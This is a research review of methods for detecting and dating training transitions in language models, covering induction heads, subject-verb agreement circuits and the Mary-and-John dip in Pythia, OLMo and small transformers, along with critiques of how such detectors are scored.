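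The map also contained a cluster the team hadn't expected. Tokens made of spaces or line breaks that follow a run of other spaces had moved away from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it. At the end of training, they formed a projection the team calls the spacing fin, along which the number of preceding spaces generally grows. The team infers that the model counts spaces, possibly with many heads at once, but can't explain how. All four seeds have the fin at the end of training, but only one other seed showed the same early separation. The team warns that the fin's prominence probably depends on their tokenizer, which often treats a single space as its own token.

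### Splitting the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, took a different route. They start from the observation that many sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth loss curve. To find the drops, they split the loss in two ways: by token, and by direction of movement in parameter space. For token x and direction b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

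(gradient of x's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b),

plus a small correction for curvature. If x's loss falls by 2 for each unit of movement along b, and the parameters move 0.05 units, this direction gets credit for a drop of 0.1. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive points in training. The team calls the method POLCA. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

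The experiment on English text used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia for 14,000 steps, or about 115 million tokens. It followed 12,600 tokens at checkpoints 200 steps apart. Some clusters made grammatical sense, such as one of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another of noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Several clusters changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Of 26 usable directions, 22 had at least one cluster that a short label based on parts of speech could describe.

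All the quantitative controls come from a second model, which learned to add three-digit numbers. The team knew which of its tokens required carrying a digit and could count how many of them were in the same cluster. The last column gives the share of clusters whose sharpest bend came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

| Signal used for clustering | Highest share of carry tokens in a cluster | Clusters with a late break |
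|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss per token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Even random directions recovered the carrying skill fairly well, so most of the gain on that measure comes from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used. The choice of directions matters much more for finding late changes. The late-break measure uses the formula of Chen and colleagues, which counts late breaks of any size. The team also tuned the clustering and chose the directions on this task, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

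The language results have no comparable control. The team named the clusters after seeing them and doesn't report how often a random group of tokens would get an equally short label. They also didn't compare any cluster with a mechanism whose formation was dated by another method, though this looks feasible. For batches of 64 sequences of 128 tokens, the formula of Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 6,100, well inside the run, although the very low learning rate might delay them. If they did form, prefix-matching scores at the existing checkpoints would date them to within 200 steps. One could then check whether POLCA groups the tokens that repeat an earlier pair and places the drop in their loss at the same time.

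### Hits, misses and false alarms when the list is incomplete

To grade a detector, we need a list of the changes that really happened. For a model trained on real text we have only part of that list, and this affects the three possible outcomes differently:

- A **hit** is an alarm that falls in or next to the dating interval of a verified mechanism.
- A **miss** is a verified mechanism that forms without an alarm near it.
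- A **false alarm** is an alarm at a point where nothing relevant changed.

We can count a detector's hits and misses against known mechanisms, but we can't count its false alarms the same way, because an alarm that matches no known mechanism may be a mistake or may come from a mechanism nobody has identified yet. If a detector raises four alarms and one matches a verified mechanism, between 25 and 100 percent of its alarms are correct, and we can't narrow that range from the data.

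The LLC studies of small models contain examples of each difficulty:

| Event | Alarm from the whole-model LLC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads start to form, about step 8,500 | Boundary at 8,500 | Hit |
| Second induction head forms several thousand steps after the first | No separate boundary | Miss |
| LLC falls between steps 400 and 900 in the one-layer model | Boundary before the bigram one | Undecided |
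| Spacing tokens separate on the map by step 9,000 | None clearly tied to it | Undecided, as no mechanism is known |
| LLC pauses again after step 17,000 in some seeds | Extra boundaries in three of five runs | Undecided |

The lack of an explanation for stage 5 doesn't make it a false alarm. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during the stage, and *Embryology of a Language Model* still lists its main changes as undetermined. But the stage exists partly because the rule divides all of training into stages, so there has to be a last one. It begins at step 17,000 because the LLC levelled off there, when the induction heads had finished forming, so its starting boundary marks the end of a known change.

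The extra boundaries inside stage 5 are the real test of the detector. They appeared in three of five seeds, at a point in training where the LLC estimates are noisy, and the team drew no conclusions from them. They could be noise, or they could mark a change whose timing varies between runs, as late changes often do. Later work found two changes in this period. Memorized sequences moved from first-layer to second-layer heads between step 8,500 and the end of training, and the spacing fin fully rejoined the main body of the map only after step 17,500. Neither change has been tied to a particular extra boundary, so the boundaries may still be noise even though the model was changing during stage 5.

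A single hit can also be luck. If a detector places alarms at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000, and we accept any alarm within 20 percent of the transition's true step, one alarm has about a 6 percent chance of a hit and four alarms have about a 21 percent chance of at least one. Repeating the run with new seeds only partly rules out coincidence, because a detector that always fires at about step 8,500 for some unrelated reason would hit every time.

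A better test is to change when induction heads form and check whether the detected transition moves too. Batch size affects this timing, so training the same two-layer model with, say, 25 and 400 sequences per batch should shift the rise in prefix-matching scores by thousands of steps. If the LLC boundary shifted with it while the bigram boundary moved differently, it would be very hard to argue that the LLC boundary matched the induction transition by coincidence. A second version would stop the loss from rewarding copying, as Şahin and colleagues did, so that the abrupt transition disappears. If a detector still reported a transition at the usual step, we could count it as a false alarm.

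## What do detectors report in larger models such as Pythia and OLMo?

Researchers have run several detectors on the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, using signals other than the LLC. In Pythia, most of the flags fall between steps 64 and about 1,600, when syntactic heads and induction heads also form. However, so much else changes during those steps that it is hard to attribute a flag to any one mechanism. Only Xu compared a signal with induction scores measured in the same model, and only for heads already known to become induction heads.

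### Participation ratio: how varied is a head's output?

Xu computed a participation ratio (PR) for one head at a time, on the same random-token sequences as the selectivity test. Xu recorded the vector that the head adds at the final token, the second A, in each of the 2,000 sequences. For a head in Pythia 1B, this gives a matrix with 2,000 rows and 256 columns. A singular value decomposition then finds the independent directions in the matrix and gives each one a size σ. The PR is

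PR = exp(−Σ p(i) · ln p(i)), with p(i) = σ(i)² / Σ σ(j)².

The PR is 1 if all the output vectors lie along one direction, and k if they spread evenly over k directions. With shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent, it is 2.8. Most authors use "PR" for a slightly different formula, 1 / Σ p(i)², which gives 2.7 here.

The PR should rise when a head specializes. A head that spreads its attention evenly over about 250 random tokens writes roughly the same average for every sequence, so its PR is low. If it instead attends to one token and copies it, it writes a different vector for each sequence, so its PR is high. This is true whichever token the head attends to, because all the tokens are random.

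### Does the participation ratio give early warning?

Xu's main example is L4H4, the most selective induction head in the fully trained Pythia 1B. Xu's threshold for an induction head is a selectivity of 50.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | PR | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
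| 143,000 | 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu reports that the PR jumps at 0.54 billion tokens and selectivity passes the threshold at 6.3 billion, a ratio of about 12. Part of that gap comes from the checkpoints Xu chose, which skip steps 1,000 and 2,000. The best head had already reached a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000. Xu doesn't say which head it was, but if it was L4H4, the ratio falls to about 4.

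The first jump probably marks a different change. At step 256, L4H4 gave the correct token only a fifth of the attention it gave an average position, so it wasn't even a weak induction head. Over the next 256 steps, selectivity rose to 3.9 while the PR fell by half. The PR at step 256 was almost the same as at the end of training, when selectivity was about 900 times higher. L4H4 may at first have copied some other token, such as the current one or the one before it. Xu's screen also scores heads for those patterns, so L4H4's other scores at step 256 could show whether it did.

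The second rise in PR, between steps 512 and 3,000, does accompany induction. There are no PR values for the checkpoints in between, so we can't tell whether PR rose before selectivity or at the same time.

Xu reports that the PR was high at or before the threshold crossing in all ten of the final induction heads examined across Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. But two of OLMoE's four heads were already above the threshold at its first public checkpoint, so they can't show that the PR rose first. The test also started from heads that had become induction heads. To judge whether a jump in PR is a useful warning, we need to know how many other heads had the same jump and never became induction heads. Suppose 40 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads jumped by step 256, including all three final induction heads. Then only 7.5 percent of the heads that jumped would have become induction heads, compared with 2.3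 percent of heads picked at random.

Xu accepts that the PR shows specialization in general. When Xu ranked heads by their PR over the whole of training, attention sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers placed above the induction heads. In heads that later lost the induction pattern, the PR fell along with selectivity, so the two are related, but the PR alone doesn't show what a head has specialized in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes nearly all evidence for early warning as retrospective, because researchers start from a finished mechanism and look for its precursors in saved checkpoints.

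### The ignition index and its flag at step 256

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, took a signal from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it crosses a threshold and suddenly becomes available throughout the brain, an event called ignition. Rahbar asked whether linguistic information appears just as abruptly from one layer of a language model to the next. For each layer, Rahbar trained a linear probe to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy:

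accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

Here ℓ₀ is the layer where the curve is halfway up, and the steepness β is the ignition index. Rahbar averaged this index over seven linguistic tasks and several levels of deliberate damage to the input.

The index measures abruptness across layers, so a transition in training would appear as a change in the index between checkpoints. Rahbar computed it at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and ran PELT, an algorithm that splits a series into segments with different averages. In the 410M model, PELT placed a boundary at step 256. The index averaged 39.6 before that step and 66.0 from then on, a 67 percent rise.

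That rise depends on a single checkpoint, step 1,000, where the index peaked near 300, the highest value the fitting procedure allows. Rahbar calls the peak a likely artefact of noisy curves. The index values at the ten checkpoints from step 256 on total about 660, but the nine other than step 1,000 average about 40, the same as before the boundary.

The data can also hardly distinguish an index β of 39.6 from one of 66.0. Rahbar converts β into the number of layers over which accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 percent of its range, 4.39/β, which is 0.11 layers for the first value and 0.07 for the second. Probes exist only at whole layers, so both curves describe a jump from one layer to the next.

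In Pythia-1.4B, PELT found no boundary. The index was between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and near zero from step 4,000 on. Yet the finished model scored 176 in Rahbar's main comparison. The training series used only 200 sentences per task, far fewer than the main comparison, which may explain the difference. Rahbar also ran a control on the finished models, in which shuffling the labels lowered the average index from 113 to 12. This shows that the index responds to real linguistic information, but not that it is stable enough to date a change.

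Rahbar had predicted a jump when induction heads form and dated this to step 2,000, citing Olsson and colleagues. In Pythia, induction heads have been measured to form between steps 512 and 1,000, so step 256 would precede them by a factor of two to four rather than eight. Aoyama and Wilcox first saw syntactic heads in the same model, Pythia-410M, at step 256. Most of Rahbar's tasks are grammatical, so the index could plausibly pick up syntactic heads, but a flag that rests on one doubtful checkpoint is weak evidence that it did.

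### A phase diagram for Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked at how a model's representations of whole documents change from layer to layer. They took all the token vectors of a document at a given layer and calculated two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d = (tr C)² / tr C².

C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors within the document, δ is the difference between the document's average vector and the average for other documents, and tr sums a matrix's diagonal. The number u is high when documents are easy to tell apart. The number d is the usual participation ratio, computed over a document's tokens instead of a head's outputs. For example, if the tokens vary in three independent directions with variances 2, 1 and 1, then tr C = 4, tr C² = 6 and d = 2.7. If |δ|² = 3, then u = 1.2.

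Each layer is then a point on a plot with u and d as axes, and a document traces a path as it passes through the model. The team ran 96 long documents through eight trained models and 156 versions with random weights. In the trained models, the paths ended in a small central region that the team calls the working phase, while in most of the random ones they drifted away from it.

The team then placed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on the map. Almost none of the points from the deeper half of the model were in the working phase at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512. The team also measured inertia, the degree to which a document's movement at one layer continues its movement at the layer before. Inertia was about 0.29 in the random networks and zero in the trained ones, and in Pythia it dropped to near zero between steps 256 and 512.

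None of the eight trained models was a Pythia model, so the team could not have tuned the boundary of the working phase to fit Pythia's training. But a model's position on the map doesn't by itself show that it has reached the working phase, because the untrained Pythia at step 0 also falls inside that region. The team attributes this to chance, since the model's inertia was still that of a random network. The change in inertia isn't fully independent confirmation, because a weighted average of the values for the two phases reproduces it.

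The phase diagram places the change between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens, and the induction interval begins at 1.07 billion. Song and colleagues didn't measure induction heads and mention them only as another example of an abrupt change. They also didn't identify which components move the paths into the working phase, so their transition has no verified mechanism.

### Crosscoders: what changed between checkpoints

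A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features, where each feature is a direction in a model's vectors that is active for only some inputs. It differs from similar methods in that it learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together. Each feature has the same activation in all of them but a separate direction in each:

activations f = ReLU(Σ E(c) · x(c) + b), summed over checkpoints c

reconstruction of x(c) = D(c) · f + b(c).

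Here x(c) is the model's vector at checkpoint c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, D and the constants b so that few features are active at once. A feature is effectively missing at a checkpoint if its direction in D(c) has almost no length.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features each on the middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. The team chose the checkpoints beforehand from plots of subject-verb agreement accuracy and of the similarity between checkpoints' activations, so the crosscoders did not find the transitions. For Pythia they chose steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, and for OLMo they chose 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. Xu's disputed dates for OLMo's first strong induction heads, 10 to 23 billion tokens, fall between the checkpoints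 at 4 billion and 33 billion, which are too far apart to support either side.

The team then used the crosscoders to estimate how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form at each checkpoint, and expressed each feature's effects as shares of their total across checkpoints. A feature for tokens ending in "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000, so it mattered mostly early in training. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Features continued to appear and disappear after accuracy had levelled off, much as induction heads do.

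Induction heads form in Pythia between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 2,000, so the same crosscoder may contain features related to copying. The team would have missed them because it selected features by their effect on agreement. Selecting features by their effect on predictions of repeated random tokens would test this directly.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, developed a crosscoder that does produce a date. They describe two earlier checkpoint crosscoders, by Bayazit and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues (2026), which learned from activations on 400 million and 800 million tokens of text. Their crosscoder uses only a model's weights and learns features of the readout, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits and has one row per vocabulary token.

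He and colleagues used 32 checkpoints from each of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. They combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the features' directions rotate, into a score that is high only when all six are high at once. To see how high the score gets by chance, they shifted each measure in time by a separate random amount and recomputed the score.

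In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600. The p-values were 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. Of 21 crosscoders trained with different settings, 20 gave the same window. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but about 12 percent of the random shifts matched this result, so it doesn't count as a detection.

This is the only study here that estimates how often its detector would raise such an alarm by chance, and it also changed what the detector measures. The team trained small models of 31 million parameters with different learning rates for the readout. Each fourfold increase in that rate moved the typical feature's peak earlier, from step 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warm-up period had no effect on the peak, which matters because Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, inside the flagged window.

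These results show that the signal follows the readout, but not that it follows induction heads. He et al. note that their window, 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training, is close to the roughly 1 to 2 percent at which Olsson et al. placed the formation of induction heads in large models, but they didn't measure prefix matching.

### A toy-task marker that disappears in real pretraining

A signal that works on small artificial tasks may have nothing to mark in a real model. Wang and Du (2026), in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested one such signal on Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters. They took the change in every parameter between neighbouring checkpoints and marked the largest tenth as active. They then linked the parameters in a random network and let each active one pass 30 percent of its value to its neighbours, repeating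 this until none was above the original threshold. The total number of active parameters, counted over all rounds, is the size of the cascade. Comparing five model sizes gives an exponent D, where

cascade size ∝ (number of parameters)^D.

If D is 1, doubling the model's size doubles the cascade's size. In earlier experiments on toy tasks, D crossed 1 at about the time the network began to generalize. In Pythia it stayed close to 1 for most of training, without a sharp crossing. Wang and Du based their summary of Pythia on steps 4,000 to 73,000, which excludes the early transitions, so their result gives little evidence about whether D would change when induction heads form. Calculating each value of D also requires models of several sizes, so the method can't date a change in a single model.

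### Why a flag in early Pythia is hard to credit

The table below lists the detectors' flags alongside other changes in Pythia that have been dated. The intervals come from models of different sizes, which probably matters little for induction heads.

| Steps | What changes | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 | PR of L4H4 rises tenfold | 1B | Xu |
| 64 to 2,000 | Agreement accuracy rises from about 50 to over 90 percent | 1B | Bayazit and colleagues |
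| 128 to 256 | Syntactic heads pass a threshold | 70M, 160M, 410M | Aoyama and Wilcox |
| 128 to 256 | Ignition index rises | 410M | Rahbar |
| 256 to 512 | Deeper layers enter the working phase | 1.4B | Song and colleagues |
| 512 to 1,000 | Induction heads form | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B | Aoyama and Wilcox; Xu |
| 512 to 1,600 | Readout reorganizes | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | He and colleagues |
| 512 to 3,000 | First attention sinks appear | 1B | Xu |
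| 1,000 to 3,000 | Accuracy on the Mary-and-John test is lowest | 160M | Dahiya and Blondin |
| 1,430 | Learning rate stops rising | All sizes | He and colleagues |

Suppose a detector flags step 1,000 in Pythia 1B. Induction heads have just formed, agreement is improving, the readout is reorganizing, and the first attention sinks may be appearing. The flag could reflect any of these changes, or several at once. If we count a hit whenever a flag falls in or next to a mechanism's interval, this one flag would count as several hits.

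Dates based on behaviour have a further problem, because a model's output depends on the readout as well as on what the earlier layers have learned. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues could tell from the final vectors whether a subject was singular or plural by step 512, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A jump in accuracy can therefore come later than the internal change that made it possible. Prefix-matching scores avoid this problem because they measure attention directly, but copying scores are still affected because they pass a head's output through the readout.

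Denser checkpoints would separate changes that happen one after another, but not changes that overlap. To separate overlapping changes, researchers have to shift the timing of one without shifting the others, or use a model in which the changes are further apart. For example, changing the readout's learning rate should shift the timing of a flag that depends on the readout. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that the share of heads acting as attention sinks jumped from 7 to 70 percent between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after the first strong induction heads appeared, so a flag at that point would have fewer rival explanations.

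### Scoring a flag against a dating interval

Counting hits would favour a detector that always reports "early in training", since that answer would never be wrong in Pythia. A better score also rewards precision. For example, each detector could get 100 points to spread over the gaps between official checkpoints, and its score would be the number it puts on the gap containing the transition.

1. The correct gap for induction heads is steps 512 to 1,000.
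2. A detector that flags one gap puts 50 points on it and 25 on each neighbouring gap, to allow for small errors.
3. A detector that flags two gaps puts 50 points on each.
4. The baseline, "early in training", covers steps 64 to 3,000. This stretch contains six gaps, so each gets about 17 points.

The table also scores the same flags against the syntactic heads, whose gap is steps 128 to 256, and assumes that both dates hold for every Pythia size:

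| Detector | Flagged steps | Points for induction heads | Points for syntactic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64 to 3,000 | 17 | 17 |
| Ignition index | 128 to 256 | 0 | 50 |
| Phase diagram | 256 to 512 | 25 | 25 |
| Readout score | 512 to 2,000 | 50 | 0 |

When the target is induction heads, the ignition index does worse than the baseline and the other two detectors do better. All three beat the baseline if we can choose between the two mechanisms after seeing the flag. But that choice also helps a detector that picks one of the six gaps at random, raising its chance of beating the baseline from three in six for induction heads alone to five in six. Researchers therefore have to name the mechanism before they run the detector.

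A detector that always fires at step 1 precedes every transition, so claims of early warning need another rule. They have to include a lead time fixed in advance, and the score has to count alarms after which no mechanism forms.

Testing a detector on more sizes of Pythia would add little, because they all appear to form induction heads at about the same step. A test should also include models such as the two-layer GPT-2 models of Aoyama and Wilcox, which formed induction heads between steps 7,800 and 15,600.

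## Which other transitions have a partly verified mechanism?

Two more transitions in Pythia come close to the standard of the induction and BERT cases. In one, models learn to match a verb to its subject. In the other, they briefly prefer the wrong name in the Mary-and-John test and then recover. For each change, a separate October 2026 study identified components behind it and confirmed their role by intervening on saved checkpoints. Neither study intervened on those components during training, so we know what produces the behaviour at a given step, but not whether the behaviour would have changed without them.

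### How Pythia learns subject-verb agreement

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. The test sentences come in pairs, such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The last noun often differs in number from the subject, so a model can't succeed by matching the verb to the nearest noun. A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb in both sentences.

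Through step 512, every model got less than 2 percent of the pairs right, well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, because the models chose the singular verb whatever the subject was. A model that always answers "is" gets half of the individual sentences right, which agrees with the accuracy of about 50 percent that Bayazit and colleagues saw at step 64. By step 2,000, the ten 410M models had a median accuracy of 96.9 percent, with a range from 88.5 to 100, and Pythia-1B had reached 99 percent. By the end of training, the median for the 410M models had fallen to 91.7 percent and the accuracy of Pythia-1B to 94.8 percent.

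The agreement gap, a continuous measure, also rose. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the incorrect verb's. The gap was near zero early in training. Its median was 3.35 at step 2,000, which makes the correct verb about 28 times as likely as the incorrect one, and 3.39 at the end of training.

The official checkpoints therefore show the change happening between steps 512 and 2,000, or 1.1 to 4.2 billion tokens, with most of the rise after step 1,000. Muckatira and colleagues' much smaller models also passed 80 percent on a simpler agreement test within 2,000 steps, but those steps covered only about 200 million tokens. So agreement may depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, as induction heads seem to.

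### Necessity and sufficiency

To find what carries agreement, Yao and colleagues gave each candidate component two scores:

necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_opp)

G is the agreement gap on the original sentence. G_avg is the gap after replacing the component's output with its average over many sentences. G_swap is the gap after replacing that output with the component's output on the paired sentence, whose subject has the opposite number. G_opp is the gap when the model reads the paired sentence, and it is negative because the other verb is now correct.

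For the circuit the team found in the fully trained Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 and G_avg is 0.76, so necessity is 2.72 / 3.48, or 78 percent. G_swap is −2.29 and G_opp is −3.48, so sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83 percent. Changing only this circuit therefore moves the model most of the way to the answer it would give for the opposite subject.

The two scores help detect different mistakes. A component could have high necessity because the model depends on it for something more basic, such as recognizing a noun, but then swapping its output would not reverse the verb. The team ranked heads by the lower of the two scores.

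### The heads change and the circuit shrinks

In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer carried the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A third head took over later. The table gives each head's score and how many neurons the model needed at the subject to reach 50 percent on both measures.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 | Neurons at the subject |
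|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 43% | 48% | Under 2% | Not reported |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 17 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 38 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 105 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

The heads already carried the signal at step 1,000. Swapping only what each head reads from the subject had almost no effect at step 256 but a large one at step 1,000, although scores at step 256 are unstable because the agreement gap is so small. The team thus tested the early heads at checkpoints close to the transition. Tracing L13H7 backward from the finished model would have dated the mechanism more than 10 billion tokens too late.

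The neuron counts are estimates, because the team tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, but the fall from 555 to 31 is far larger than any error this could cause. The fall also looks more like pruning than replacement, since all 21 neurons needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 needed at step 8,000, and 18 of those 21 were still in the final group. In eight of the ten 410M runs, the number of neurons needed fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end, though two of those eight needed more at the end than midway through training.

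The neurons also switched from one head to the other. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through L15H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7. To see which head a neuron relied on, the team changed the neuron and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the test with one head's input held fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head.

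Each of the ten 410M runs had a different strongest head, both at step 2,000 and at the end of training, when all ten were in the last third of the layers. The strongest head changed during training in six of the runs, and the three strongest heads changed in all ten. Xu had seen this kind of variation between seeds only in a small model with a planted task. Here it appears for a natural ability, so knowing the agreement heads in one run helps little in identifying those in another.

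### Eighteen neurons and one head

The final circuit in Pythia-1B works in three steps:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond at the subject if it is plural. They stay almost silent for singular nouns and for words that aren't nouns.
2. L13H7 copies this information to the position before the verb. One direction in the head's 256-dimensional output carries nearly all of it.
3. Eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the verb. Three raise the probability of the correct form, and five work against it. Ablating those five increases the agreement gap by 25 percent.

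This design fits the models' initial preference for "is", since they only have to learn to detect plural subjects.

The circuit has about 1/6,000 of the neurons in the layers and positions the team searched, and is nearly as necessary and sufficient as all of them together. The agreement gap hardly changed when the team left the circuit alone and replaced the outputs of the other neurons in those places with their outputs on a different sentence. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on 80 Wikipedia sentences, with a necessity of 73 percent and a sufficiency of 82 percent. It was much weaker when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42 percent.

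The team built the circuit partly by hand and doesn't claim that it is complete. L15H2 still carries some of the signal, and the circuit leaves out the first layer's neurons because removing them damaged the model's predictions in general. These neurons may be where the model first detects that a noun is plural. Yao and colleagues can't explain why the circuit shrinks or why the heads change.

### The dip in the Mary-and-John test

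The indirect object test gives a model a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", after which the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Researchers score the test by forced choice, comparing only the probabilities of the two names. In Dahiya and Blondin's tests, Pythia-160M's accuracy started near 50 percent, fell to 31.7 percent at step 2,000 and later reached nearly 100 percent. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept improving.

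The failure is a wrong preference between two unlikely words. At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4 percent and the correct name 1.2 percent, and its top prediction was neither name on 98.7 percent of prompts. Still, the preference also appeared with new names, new sentence patterns, hand-written sentences and names made of two tokens. Tigges and colleagues had found that Pythia models rarely get worse at a task once they start to learn it. The dip doesn't contradict this because it comes before the model has learned the task.

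Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to the order in which heads form. Heads that copy names form first and favour the name that occurs twice, and the heads that suppress this name form later.

To test the copying half, they looked for heads that made the answer worse at the low point. They kept a head if replacing its output raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over the repeated name and a third, unrelated name. They then fixed the list and tested it on different names and sentences, replacing each head's output with its average output on sentences where no name was repeated. Because the average covers many names, it can't help the model by introducing a particular rival name.

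They also tested whether these heads copy the name they read. They left the sentence unchanged but gave the heads the information the heads would have read if the first "John" had been "Mary". In the official 160M model, the score of the repeated name fell by 2.0 and the score of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads' output follows the name at that position.

The table gives the results at each model's low point. The logit difference is the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated name, so a positive change is an improvement.

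| Model | Copying heads | Change in logit difference from averaging their output | Logit difference before and after transplant | Share of final improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.80 | −0.75 to +0.85 | 35% |
| Official 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.29 | −0.70 to +1.88 | 68% |
| Official 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.38 | −0.54 to +0.98 | 41% |
| Retrained 160M | 12 of 144 | +0.18 | Not reported | Not reported |

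The chosen heads were compared with 200 groups matched for layer, attention to the names and strength of output, to test whether almost any group of heads that attends to names might have a similar effect. In the official 160M model, averaging the chosen heads improved the logit difference by 1.09 on this test's prompts, while averaging the best matched group improved it by only 0.06.

### Transplanting the suppressing head

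The last two columns show a test of the other half of the explanation. In the finished 160M model, replacing head L8H9 did the most damage. This head attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, like the copy-suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia. L8H9 gave that mention 0.9 percent of its attention at the low point and 85 percent a thousand steps later.

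Dahiya and Blondin copied the final parameters of attention head L8H9 into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else, which raised accuracy from 31.7 to 68.7 percent. Equivalent transplants raised accuracy to 89 percent in the 410M model and 81 percent in the 1B model. Across the three sizes, transplanting one head recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement in logit difference that the models make by the end of training.

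Two controls support this result. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once recovered at most 11 percent and made the 160M model slightly worse. Multiplying the early L8H9's own output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36 percent, so at step 2,000 the head was not yet performing its later function, even weakly.

Other heads also help the finished model. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced L8H9's output with an average at the end of training, accuracy fell to 78 percent, still well above chance. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressing head together with eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share recovered from 68 to 88 percent.

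The transplant shows that the finished head would have helped at step 2,000, but the recovery happened with the head as it was at step 3,000. Transplanting the step-3,000 head into the step-2,000 model would be closer to what happened during training. So would the reverse test of putting the inactive step-2,000 head into the step-3,000 model and checking whether the dip returned.

Dahiya and Blondin also considered whether the model fails to notice the repetition. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that during the dip a linear probe could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether a name had occurred before. But the same probe reached about 89 percent in a model with random parameters, so most of this accuracy comes from the input and not from training. In the full study, removing the direction that encodes repetition lowered the model's accuracy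 to 23 percent, so the information is available at the low point and helps a little even then.

One of the 21 copying heads in the official 160M model is L4H6, which Tigges and colleagues saw become a name mover at about 4 billion tokens, or roughly step 2,000. In their account of the finished circuit, other heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. Without those heads, a name mover could well copy the name that occurs most often, which is the error the model makes. This comparison assumes that both studies used the same version of Pythia-160M, which also has a version trained on deduplicated text.

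### When the dip happens

| Run | Lowest accuracy | Step | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | 31.7% | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| Official 410M | 29.3% | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| Official 1B | 36.3% | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| Official 6.9B | 32.3% | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| Official 12B | 42.0% | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| Retrained 160M | Not reported | 2,850 | 6.0 |
| Nine PolyPythias 160M runs | 14.7% to 36.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

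In the official runs, the true minimum could lie anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints, which are steps 512 and 2,000 for the 1B model. The PolyPythias runs show that the dip still occurs when the seed, data order and starting parameters change. We won't know how much its timing varies across those runs until someone reports the steps at which it occurs, and then only to within about 2,000 steps.

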